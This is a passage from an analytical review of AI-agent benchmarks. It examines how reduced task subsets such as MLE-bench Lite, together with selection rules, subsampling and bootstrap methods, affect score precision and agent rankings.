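Some of the 22 competitions are also poor tests. The maintainers list known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, and five of those are in Lite. In three of the five, human scores are so close that the best result is barely better than the median, so whether an agent wins a medal may depend on tiny differences. In a fourth, where the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza on Reddit succeeded, one column of the data reveals the answer. An agent that notices it gains 4.5 points on Lite but only 1.3 on the full suite. The fifth has columns missing from its sample submission.

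### How papers from 2026 use Lite

Researchers were already basing headline claims on Lite before 2026. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a study of search strategies, reports a rise in the Lite medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%, which is equivalent to medals in a little under two more competitions. Newer papers often claim smaller leads over the other leaderboard entries.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, an agent that carries skills over from one competition to the next. HASTE won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions (77.3%) with a 12-hour limit and without a frontier model. The paper groups it with the leading agents and notes that gaps of less than 5 points on Lite are within the noise. This threshold is sensible because one competition is worth 4.5 points. By that standard, HASTE, AIBuildAI and all three entries at 80.3% are indistinguishable.

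In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), an agent called AiScientist beats OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5 by 13.6 points on Lite, or three competitions. Both ran under the same setup, so this lead is more convincing than AiScientist's smaller lead over the official entries listed in the paper. The result still shows only that AiScientist is better on the easier competitions.

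Other papers count success differently. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) records the best medal its system ever achieved in each Lite competition, and the developers could see the grades between rounds of work. The paper states that the result is not the score of a fixed agent on a single attempt.

Keeping the best result can raise a score substantially. Suppose an agent is certain to win medals in 14 Lite competitions and has an even chance in each of the other 8. It would average 18 medals, or 81.8%, in a single pass. If the evaluator kept its best result in each competition from three passes, it would average 21 medals, or 95.5%. When scores are near the maximum, this choice affects them more than most differences between agents do.

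*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on all three groups, which allows a direct check of Lite. The paper compares the team's own system, running a DeepSeek model, with Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

| Group | Praxist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Low (Lite) | 90.9% (20 of 22) | 81.8% (18 of 22) |
| Medium | 81.6% (31 of 38) | 76.3% (29 of 38) |
| High | 60.0% (9 of 15) | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
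| All | 80.0% (60 of 75) | 73.3% (55 of 75) |

Lite ranks the systems in the same order as the full suite, but a lead of two competitions on Lite would be weak evidence alone. Praxist has only two Lite competitions left to win, so a better successor could gain at most 9.1 points on Lite, compared with up to 20 on the full suite. The comparison is also limited because each system made only one pass through the suite. Praxist's result in each competition is the attempt with the best official grade among those that passed an integrity check, and selecting attempts this way favours a system that makes many of them.

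The full MLE-bench still leaves more room for improvement than MLE-bench Lite, though less than it used to. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports 70.2% within 24 hours per competition. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% with 48 hours, 5.3 points above the best published result in its comparison, which excludes systems that used test-set feedback. That lead is hard to interpret because the runner-up had only 24 hours.

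### Dropping competitions

Small changes to the list of competitions can change a score as much as using a better agent would. If an agent wins 17 of the 22 Lite competitions and its developers drop one that it failed, its score rises from 77.3% to 81.0%, which is higher than every entry on the main leaderboard. Dropping one that it won would instead lower the score to 76.2%.

The treatment of competitions without a result can also change the gap between agents. In the Praxist comparison, Claude Code had no accepted score in five competitions after a check for cheating, and Li, Murtadha and colleagues counted these as failures. Leaving them out would have raised Claude Code's score to 55 of 70, or 78.6%, and cut Praxist's lead from 6.7 percentage points to 1.4. Counting them as failures is the better rule, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by failing to produce a result. The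 official leaderboard also counts missing runs as failures.

Removing a faulty competition is easier to justify, as long as it is dropped from every agent's score. The maintainers think the pizza competition should be removed, but they are waiting until a second version of MLE-bench to make corrections, so that existing scores remain comparable. Until then, they ask new entrants to include the faulty competitions in their totals.

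### Lists of 10, 17 and 30 competitions

Some groups choose their own lists of competitions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) analyses ten, of which six are low complexity, four are medium and none are high. That gives the low group 60% of the weight, compared with 29% in the full suite. The six include the pizza competition and one of the competitions with tightly packed human scores.

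The 17 competitions in *MLE-World*, by contrast, tend to be hard. None of the policies tested won a medal in nine of them, so a medal rate would depend only on the other eight. This is one reason the paper uses the percentile on the human leaderboard as its main measure.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses a 30-competition version, MLE-bench-30. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also uses 30 competitions. Scores on 30 competitions can differ greatly depending on how many come from each group. The next table estimates this effect for three leaderboard entries, assuming that each agent does as well on the chosen competitions as on the whole group they come from.

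| Low : medium : high | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro | Thesis | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 : 0 : 0 (Lite) | 80.3 | 65.2 | 68.2 |
| 6 : 4 : 0 (ten competitions) | 73.8 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| 22 : 8 : 0 (the 30 easiest by label) | 76.0 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| 9 : 15 : 6 (30 in proportion) | 64.6 | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| 0 : 15 : 15 (30 without easy ones) | 53.1 | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| 22 : 38 : 15 (all 75) | 64.4 | 48.4 | 35.1 |

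Famou-Agent 2.0 would score from 53% to 76% on a list of 30 competitions, depending on the mix of difficulty levels. A score on such a list is therefore not comparable to the leaderboard, or to a score on another list of 30, unless the two have a similar mix. Even the list of ten would put Thesis back ahead of R&D-Agent, because it includes some medium competitions. A list with the right proportions could still misrank agents, because the few competitions chosen from each difficulty level may suit one agent better than another.

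Evaluators can also select competitions by data type. Upgini, a data company, uses runs submitted to the official leaderboard to rank agents on tabular competitions only, with normalized scores instead of medals. Normalized scores suit them because human results in two of Lite's four tabular competitions are so close together that medals are a poor measure of the size of an improvement.

*DataMaster* (2026) keeps all 22 Lite competitions but gives the agent a program for each one and lets it change only the data, for example by removing outliers or creating new features. The model and training script stay fixed. The medal thresholds are the same as in ordinary Lite, but the score measures skill at preparing data, so it cannot show whether the agent would beat agents that write the whole solution.

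## How should a smaller subset be chosen, and how well do chosen subsets hold up?

Curators of some task suites have tried to build subsets that reproduce the full suite's ranking of agents, though the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite were not chosen to reproduce the ranking on all 75. These curators pick tasks by judgment, draw them at random from balanced groups, search by computer for the subset that best matches the full results, or keep the tasks that some past agents passed and others failed. Only the last two methods need agents' scores, and they need them from several agents on every task in the full suite.

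### Judgment and coverage

For MLS-Bench-Lite, Lyu and colleagues chose 30 of their 140 tasks. They wanted to cover all 12 research areas, include the questions central to each, and keep the subset challenging. Lite averages 2.5 tasks per area, compared with 8 to 18 in the full suite.

Lyu and colleagues chart the Lite scores of 15 models, five of which they also ran on the full suite. The full results give an idea of how much of the five models' order a list of 30 tasks could keep. The chart uses each model's first test result, and on that measure the full-suite averages are 28.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, 26.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19.5 for GPT-5.4, 18.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.5 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The spread of the Claude–Gemini gap across the 12 areas suggests that the gap between two models on a single task has a standard deviation of about 35 points. If Lite were a random draw of 30 tasks,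 the gap on Lite would differ from the gap on the full suite with a standard error of

- 35 / √30 × √(1 − 30/140) = 5.7 points

The second factor is there because the 30 tasks are also among the 140. The next table shows what this means for neighbouring models.

| Pair | Gap on all 140 tasks | Chance that a random list of 30 reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 1.6 | 39% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 11% |
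| GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek | 1.4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 1.6 | 39% |

A list of this size would probably show that Claude and Gemini are ahead of the other three, but it would give little evidence about which of the two is better. The ten models that ran only on Lite also had 8 actions and one test each, while the other five had up to 20 actions and three tests on the full suite. Comparing all 15 assumes that a model's first attempt doesn't depend on how many more it is allowed.

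TAM-Bench uses a stricter plan. Jia and colleagues crossed six types of data (text, tables, images, audio, graphs and mixtures) with three levels of difficulty and took one task for each combination, which gives 18 of 150. They also offer a 54-task version for evaluators with more resources. They calculate difficulty from each competition's human leaderboard, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When higher is better, the formula is

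- 0.4 × (1 − average score) + 0.5 × (1 − best score) + 0.1 × log₁₀(participants + 1)

A competition with a difficulty score up to 0.6 is easy, up to 0.85 is medium, and above that is hard. A competition with 999 participants, an average accuracy of 0.70 and a best accuracy of 0.90 gets 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.47, so it is easy. If the average were 0.20 and the best 0.40, it would get 0.92 and be hard.

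The formula is cheaper than asking experts, and it rated none of MLE-bench's high-complexity tasks as easy. But it will almost never rate a competition as hard if the metric has no fixed limits, as with average error. For these metrics, Jia and colleagues use the best and worst leaderboard results as the ends of the scale. The best human result is then always at the end of the scale, so the second term is always zero. Even if the average score were as bad as possible, the total could exceed 0.85 only with more than 31,000 participants. The hard tasks in the 18-task version therefore probably come almost entirely from competitions with bounded metrics such as accuracy.

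Coverage also depends on which differences between tasks the curators notice. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) offers ten "representative" problems from 40 optimization contests, which do not test AI research. Some of the original contests lasted about four hours and others one or two weeks. The published averages imply that 23 are short and 17 are long. Kendall's tau between the short-contest and long-contest rankings of the 12 models in the main results, which each got one attempt, is 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the short contests and tied for ninth on the long ones. A ten-problem list with too many short contests would therefore favour Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if it covered every subject.

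### Balanced random draws

A curator can sort tasks into groups and draw a fixed number from each at random, instead of picking tasks by hand. This keeps the draw from including too many tasks from one group by chance. It helps more when the groups differ more.

Balancing a subset by difficulty can make an agent's score much more precise than balancing it by field. Suppose an agent passes 20% of the tasks in one field, 50% in a second and 80% in a third, and the fields are equally large. Its score on 30 tasks drawn at random from the whole pool has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. Drawing ten tasks from each field reduces this to 8.0. If the curator could instead sort the tasks by difficulty, so that the agent passed 95% of one half and 5% of the other, drawing 15 from each half would reduce it to 4.0. Balancing by difficulty adds less precision to the estimated gap between two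 agents, because both attempt the same tasks and a hard task usually lowers both scores.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of balanced lists in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, although their benchmark measures teamwork rather than AI research. Its 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut. They split the tasks into a public list of 160, with 20 for each aspect, and a private list of 80, with ten for each, and scored 18 models on both.

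The two lists put 141 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order. Tau, calculated from the published scores, is 0.84, and rho is 0.94. The agreement is much weaker among the four best models.

| Model | 160 public tasks | 80 private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7 (1) | 72.7 (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.9 (2) | 75.8 (1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.9 (3) | 71.7 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6 (4) | 72.9 (2) |

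Three of the six pairs of models in this table switch order between the two lists, so tau among these four models is 0. The 95% intervals for their private scores extend 5 to 7 points either way, more than the 4.1 points between first and last. The same four models lead both lists, but these scores can't establish the order among them.

### Searching for the best match

A computer can search for the subset whose scores come closest to the full results. The simplest version is a greedy search:

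1. Start with an empty list.
2. Try adding each remaining task, and measure how well the enlarged list predicts the agents' full scores.
3. Keep the task that helps most, and repeat until the list is long enough.

The danger, as with the search behind AIRS-Bench, is that the list fits the peculiarities of the agents that guided it.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, searched more carefully for a subset and then tested it on new agents. Their benchmark asks agents to fix 350 real software problems in eight groups of programming languages, so it measures coding, not AI research. They started with 21 agents, made by combining seven scaffolds with three models, and divided each language group's tasks into four equal difficulty levels by how often these agents solved them. They then took two tasks from the easiest level, three from each of the middle levels and two from the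 hardest, for ten per language group and 80 in total.

Zheng and colleagues searched for a subset by repeatedly swapping a chosen task for another from the same language and difficulty group. They aimed to match each agent's pass rate on the full benchmark in each language, and penalized subsets that misordered two agents whose full-benchmark pass rates differed by more than 5 points. They also rejected subsets whose average cost per task was too far from the full benchmark's. To choose the size, they repeated the search under nine settings. Two needed at least eight tasks per language, three needed nine and four needed ten, so they used ten.

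The resulting list, Lite-80, costs about a quarter as much to run as the full benchmark. On the 21 agents used in the search, its pass rates differ from the full ones by 0.81 points on average. Six agents that were not used in the search provide a better test. Their pass rates on Lite-80 were within 1.70 points of the full ones, and they ranked in the same order. A plain random draw of 80 tasks would typically miss an agent's full pass rate by about 4.7 points, so the balancing and the search appear to have worked.

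The test is limited because none of the six agents combined a new scaffold with a new model. Five paired one of the original scaffolds with a model from outside the search, and the sixth paired a new scaffold with one of the original models. Lite-80 may also be unable to rank agents with close scores correctly. With each of the three models in the main comparison, the best scaffold, Hermes Agent, leads the second, OpenClaw, by only 1.9 points on the full benchmark, and a single task on Lite-80 is worth 1.25 points.

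### Keeping tasks that 30% to 70% of agents passed

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a rule that requires no search. The evaluator keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed and runs new agents only on those.

The reasoning comes from item response theory, which Mang and colleagues also used to put agents and tasks on one scale. Suppose that an agent's chance *p* of passing a task rises along an S-shaped curve with the agent's strength. A single result then carries an amount of information about that strength, known as Fisher information, equal to

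- *p* × (1 − *p*)

The quantity p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing a task, is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.21 at 30% or 70%, to half its maximum at about 15% or 85%, and to about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. A task the agent passes 5% of the time is therefore worth about a fifth as much as one it passes half the time.

For example, a slightly stronger agent might have a 56% chance of solving a task, and a weaker one 44%. A few dozen tasks like it will probably be enough to tell the two apart. On a much harder task, the same difference in strength might give chances of 6.3% and 3.9%. Both agents will usually fail, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from each run.

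The theory alone would allow a band from 15% to 85%. Ndzomga chose a narrower one before seeing the results, to remove about half the tasks, and checked other bands afterwards. Keeping tasks between 10% and 90% gave a rho of about 0.98 with the full ranking but removed only about 30% of the tasks. The 30–70% band gave 0.95 and removed 60%. The 45–55% band removed 90%, but agreement was lower and less consistent.

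### Results on eight benchmarks

Ndzomga tested the rule on published results from eight agent benchmarks. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a test of writing scientific code, are close to research work. The table shows Spearman's rho between the ranking on the subset and the ranking on the full benchmark, averaged over several tests. The greedy search and the random draws used the same number of tasks as the 30–70% rule.

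| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Kept by the rule | Rho, 30–70% rule | Rho, greedy search | Rho, random draws: average (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 101 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 (0.96) |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 32 | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 (0.87) |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 26 | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 (0.71) |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 (0.70) |
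| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 22 | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.81 (0.54) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 28 | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 (0.70) |
| CORE-Bench Hard (rerunning papers) | 38 | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 (0.59) |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 24 | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 (−0.19) |

The rule removes 44% to 70% of the tasks on the first seven benchmarks. Ndzomga excludes SciCode from the main results because only four of its tasks fall in the band, and agents fail most of the others. That exclusion matters for AI research suites, where many tasks are also too hard for most agents. On FrontierCS 2, no agent passed a third of the tasks.

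On benchmarks that many agents had run, the choice of method hardly mattered. On Terminal-Bench, greedy search did slightly better than the rule, and even the worst random draw reached 0.96. The rule helped most on benchmarks with fewer agents and less consistent results. Across the seven benchmarks, it beat the average random draw by 0.05, but a curator who chooses at random makes only one draw, which may be worse than average.

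The rule works mainly because it leaves out very hard tasks. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, it reaches a rho of 0.91, and keeping only the easiest tasks reaches 0.89, because on several benchmarks the easiest tasks mostly fall in the 30–70% band. Keeping the hardest tasks gives 0.64, the worst result of any method tested. Curators who keep a short list challenging, as Lyu and colleagues wanted to for MLS-Bench-Lite, may therefore make it worse at ranking agents if they score tasks as pass or fail.

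The faulty tasks that Nadgir and colleagues found in CORE-Bench Hard show a risk of choosing tasks by pass rate. The rule drops a task that no agent can answer, but a task with a shortcut that only some agents notice could easily have a pass rate between 30% and 70% and be kept.

### New agents, new scaffolds and later dates

A subset is useful only if it works for new agents. Ndzomga tested this in five ways, each time choosing the tasks without using the agents under test. The table below shows results for the best selection method on each benchmark, with the average of all methods in brackets. R² measures how well the subset predicts agents' scores on the full benchmark. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average score for every agent, and negative if they are worse.

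| Agents under test | Rho | Tau | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, scaffold already seen | 0.96 (0.86) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.65) |
| One at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.90 (0.74) |
| All agents with an unseen scaffold | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| Each new agent, in order of date | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.71 (0.52) |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.79) | 0.54 (0.46) |

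Chosen subsets predict the order of agents much better than their scores. With an unseen scaffold, the subset still orders 90% of agent pairs correctly, but R² drops from 0.90 to 0.65. On Mind2Web, R² became negative even though the rank correlation (rho) stayed above 0.90.

Ndzomga offers a simple explanation. An agent's full score is roughly

- *α* × (score on the subset) + *β* + *ε*

where *α* and *β* are the same for all agents and *ε* is a remainder particular to each agent. A new scaffold may change *α* and *β*, which spoils predicted scores but leaves the order intact as long as *α* is positive. For example, agents that score 30%, 40% and 50% on the full benchmark might score 20%, 45% and 70% on the subset. Two agents change places only if their remainders differ by more than *α* times their gap on the subset. That rarely happens to agents that are far apart, but it easily happens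 to two that are close.

The range of 0.90 to 0.96 is also somewhat inflated because it uses the best method for each benchmark, which an evaluator can't know in advance. The 30–70% rule alone gives similar correlations where it applies, 0.93 for unseen scaffolds and 0.95 for agents in order of date. But the overlap between the subset and the full list raises the correlation, as it does for MLE-bench Lite, and on τ-bench the subset is more than half of the full list. On most benchmarks, the test on a random fifth of the agents includes only three to eight, too few for a precise rank correlation. All the benchmarks except Terminal-Bench also include only two scaffolds, so their unseen-scaffold test consists of learning from one and testing on the other.

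### A wide range of agents raises the correlation

A rank correlation depends on the agents as well as on the subset. Suppose a subset gives each agent's full score plus or minus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ordinary correlation between subset scores and full scores is then

- *S* / √(*S*² + 5²)

where *S* is the standard deviation of the agents' full scores. If the agents range widely and *S* is 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. If they are all close together and *S* is 3 points, it is 0.51. The subset is equally accurate in both cases, and only the group of agents has changed.

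*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in an extreme form. The benchmark has 90 robot-arm puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts, and does not test AI research. In the version where agents can read the simulator's full state, four agents solve 73% to 86% of the tasks and three solve 4% to 32%. The puzzles fall into six types, and each type can serve as an example of a badly chosen subset. The next table compares the agents' ranking on each type with their ranking on all 90 tasks, using correlations calculated from the published scores.

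| Type of puzzle | Tasks | Leading agent | Tau, all seven agents | Tau, four strongest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking parts | 23 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Assembly | 20 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Narrow passage | 13 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Untangling | 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Threading | 11 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Shape control | 10 | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.59 | −0.55 |
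| Average | | | 0.74 | 0.13 |

With all seven agents, even these lopsided subsets appear to keep most of the order. The 12 pairs that combine a strong agent with a weak one have the same order on every task type, and those pairs alone would give an average tau of 0.57 if the order within each group were random. Among the four strongest agents, the average agreement is close to zero, and each of the four leads on at least one type.

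A high correlation is therefore much weaker evidence about the top two agents than it looks. Evaluators who publish a subset could also report the correlation among the strongest five or ten agents, and the largest gap between two agents on the full suite that the subset reversed.

### The published checks side by side

The next table lists checks on subsets of AI research suites and other suites. The figures for ALE-Bench, RoboARC and the teamwork benchmark compare parts of a suite that differ by design, so they illustrate how the choice of subset can affect results, but they don't test a recommended subset.

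| Suite | AI research? | Comparison | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Yes | 20 tasks against about 100 | 14, all used in choosing the tasks | Same order, averages within 0.02 |
| MLE-bench Lite | Yes | 22 tasks against 75 | 28 | Tau 0.89 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Partly | 15 tasks against 45 | 38, each unseen in turn | Rho 0.92 |
| Six other benchmarks in Ndzomga | No | 30–70% rule against the full list | 13 to 101, each unseen in turn | Rho 0.92 to 0.99 |
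| Claw-SWE-Bench | No (coding) | 80 tasks against 350 | 6 unseen | Same order, scores within 1.7 points |
| Teamwork benchmark | No | 160 tasks against 80 others | 18 | Tau 0.84, different leader |
| ALE-Bench | No (optimization contests) | 23 short contests against 17 long | 12 | Tau 0.52 |
| RoboARC | No (robotics) | One type of puzzle against all 90 | 7 | Tau 0.59 to 0.90 |

The best evidence on whether a chosen subset holds up for agents that weren't used to choose it comes from outside AI research. Among the AI research suites, AIRS-Bench checked its subset on the same agents that had guided the selection, and the tasks in MLE-bench Lite were not chosen to match the ranking of agents on the full benchmark.

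### When new agents are stronger than the old ones

The formula for information uses one agent's chance of passing a task, whereas the 30–70% rule uses the share of past agents that passed it. These can be very different when the agent is much stronger than past agents. The next table is for an agent that passes 88% of the tasks on which an average past agent has a 50% chance.

| Average past agent's chance | Strong agent's chance | Information about the average agent | Information about the strong agent |
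|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 76% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The rule would keep tasks like those in the first three rows and drop the last two, which are the most informative about the strong agent. A subset chosen this way may rank the whole field well but separate the newest leaders poorly. An evaluator who cares about the leaders could calculate the pass rates from recent strong agents only, but would then have fewer results to use.

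Ndzomga observes that the chosen tasks on Terminal-Bench became less suitable over time, and that a sudden jump in ability can make them outdated faster than gradual progress does. The chronological test covered about three and a half months from October 2025, so it can't show how well a subset lasts for a year or more. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if rho falls below 0.75. That threshold is loose, because with six agents, rho is still 0.83 if the leader drops to third place.

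### Lists of about ten tasks

Very short task lists make even large differences in scores uncertain. NatureBench Lite is a reduced version of NatureBench, which has agents try to match published scientific results. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a paper on a model trained for machine learning engineering, uses NatureBench Lite to test whether gains on Kaggle-style tasks carry over to other science. Replacing the original model with the trained one raised the share of matched results from 50% to 70%. In a separate comparison, a new search scaffold raised the share from 20% to 50%.

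These rates are all multiples of ten, as they would be on a list of ten equally weighted tasks. On such a list, the trained model would have matched two more results than the original, and the new scaffold three more than the old one. Even if neither change made any task worse, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.5 for two tasks and 0.25 for three, so chance could easily explain either gain. The same trained model raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.4% to 60.6%, on more than twice as many tasks.

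### What it costs to build and keep a subset

Choosing tasks by pass rate requires first running some agents on the full benchmark. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents give a usable first selection and that about 15 are needed for a stable one. After that, the median saving is about $447 per new agent across the seven benchmarks, excluding Terminal-Bench, which has no cost data. That estimate assumes the remaining tasks cost the same on average as the ones removed.

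Few AI research suites have enough full runs to apply the rule reliably. MLS-Bench has five, so a pass rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and the rule would keep tasks that two or three agents passed. Even in the ideal case, where each agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, the rule would wrongly drop the task 37.5% of the time. With ten agents, that error falls to 11%. MLS-Bench and AIRS-Bench also give graded scores, so an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as a pass. Ndzomga tested only benchmarks with pass/fail or nearly pass/fail results.

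Another way to save money is to run every agent on the subset and only the leaders on the remaining tasks. For 15 models on MLS-Bench, running all of them on Lite and the top three on the other 110 tasks would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, compared with 10,600 for running everything. But choosing the leaders is difficult. Given the standard error of 5.7 points estimated above, a cautious evaluator would include every model within about 11 points of the top score, which would be all of the five models with full results except Qwen.

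## How often does another draw of tasks produce another winner?

An evaluator can run every agent on a short list of tasks and then run only the leaders on the rest. This works if another short list would have produced the same leaders. An evaluator who already has full results can check this by drawing many random lists of tasks from the suite and ranking the agents on each one (subsampling).

1. Choose a list length *k*, smaller than the number of tasks in the suite.
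2. Draw *k* tasks at random without replacement, so that no task appears twice.
3. Average every agent's scores on those *k* tasks, and record the winner and the order.
4. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times with new draws.
5. Report the share of draws in which the winner differs from the winner on the full suite.

All agents must get the same tasks in each draw, because otherwise an agent could win by getting easier ones. Extra draws make the reported share more precise, but they add no information about the agents. If the true share is 25%, 2,000 draws give a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

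### Every shorter version of MLRC-Bench

When a suite is very small, an evaluator can check every possible list of tasks instead of drawing lists at random. The next table shows the results for MLRC-Bench, using the published scores of its seven agents on its seven tasks. Gemini leads on the full suite.

| Tasks in the list | Possible lists | Gemini first | Another agent first | Other winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
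| 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 (0%) | |
| 5 | 21 | 19 | 2 (10%) | Claude 2 |
| 4 | 35 | 22 | 13 (37%) | Claude 6, GPT-4o 3, GPT-4o with AI ideas 3, GPT-4o with human ideas 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 12 | 23 (66%) | Claude 8, GPT-4o 7, GPT-4o with AI ideas 7, Llama 1 |

The top scores on a few lists are nearly tied, so unrounded scores could change some counts by one or two. The winner depends mainly on two tasks, unlearning and rainfall. Claude wins only on lists without unlearning, GPT-4o only on lists with rainfall but not unlearning, and GPT-4o with AI ideas only on lists with unlearning.

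*AgentHPOBench* has 30 tasks in which an agent adjusts the settings of a machine learning program over five rounds. Its main score limits each task to between −1 and 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by an average of 0.407 to 0.305, or about 3 points in total. Two agents can differ by at most 2 points on any one task, so removing a single task cannot reverse their order.

The suite also reports each result as a percentage of a published reference, with no upper limit. Claude leads on this measure too, by 79.5% to 76.7%, but it scored 258% to GPT-5.5's 162% on one task, a regression problem about yachts. Without that task, GPT-5.5 leads by 73.7% to 73.3%. A random list of 15 tasks leaves out the yacht task half the time, and the two agents are then almost level. Based on a calculation from the published results, GPT-5.5 would overtake Claude in a little over a quarter of all such lists.

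### Drawing with replacement

The bootstrap is a related method in which the evaluator draws *n* tasks with replacement from a suite of *n* tasks, so some appear more than once and others not at all. A bootstrap list from seven tasks contains 4.6 different tasks on average.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the gap between two agents. The average gap on a random list then varies around the gap on the full suite with a standard deviation of about

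- subsampling: *σ* × √(1/*k* − 1/*n*)
- bootstrap: *σ* / √*n*

Drawing half of the tasks without replacement, such as 15 of 30, changes a ranking about as much as a bootstrap of all the tasks does.

When a suite has several runs of each task, the evaluator should draw tasks and keep all of a task's runs together. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. With that correlation, 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks, carry about as much information as 34 independent results. Drawing runs individually would make the scores look much more certain than they are. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a suite of 100 coding tasks, rerunning the agents barely changed the scores, and most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the suite.

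The bootstrap also overstates how stable a narrow lead is. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one leads by one standard error because the tasks happened to suit it. A new set of tasks would be equally likely to put either agent first. But the bootstrap resamples the original tasks, which favored the leader, so the same agent leads in about 84% of draws.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reduce this error by drawing fewer tasks than the suite contains, still with replacement. The smaller lists are noisier, so an entry with a small lead comes first less often. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, they made 5,000 draws of 268 tasks each. Two of the 173 entries were tied for first place with 79.2%. These two came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%.

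A new draw of tasks would probably lower the leader's score as well. The leader is usually good and lucky, and its luck doesn't carry over to other tasks. If ten agents were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be 7.7 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse and estimate that it adds 0.9 points to the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. In 2025, 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score were smaller than 0.9 points.

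They checked their correction by ranking models on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, none of which tests AI research, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points without the correction and by 0.73 with it. The errors should be smaller on the full task lists, which are twice as long.

### Ten algorithms on 57 datasets

The largest direct measurement of how often the winner changes concerns learning algorithms, not AI agents. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control something, such as a robot arm, from recordings of earlier behaviour. They tuned each algorithm separately on each dataset. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 1 matches the average result in the recordings.

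Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms on 57 datasets by two measures, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1. ACT, an algorithm that imitates short sequences of actions, came first on both. They then drew 2,000 random subsets of the datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm came first on both measures.

| Datasets in the subset | Draws with another winner on both measures |
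|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

The winner on either measure alone must change at least as often as the table shows, because the table leaves out draws in which the two measures disagree. The rate falls slowly as the list of datasets grows. When the list doubles from 10 to 20 datasets, about one draw in six still produces a different winner.

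Omi and colleagues also searched the 8,000 subsets for ones that favour particular algorithms.

| Winner by a clear margin on both measures | Datasets in the subset | How the algorithm works |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 12 | Imitates short sequences of actions |
| Decision Transformer (DT) | 10 | Predicts the next action, given a target for the total reward |
| BCQ | 12 | Estimates the value of actions but stays close to those in the recordings |

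These three subsets are extreme cases, and the percentages in the first table show the results of typical draws. The subsets are not unusually small, though. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer evaluated it on 12 combinations of environment and dataset, the same number as in two of these subsets.

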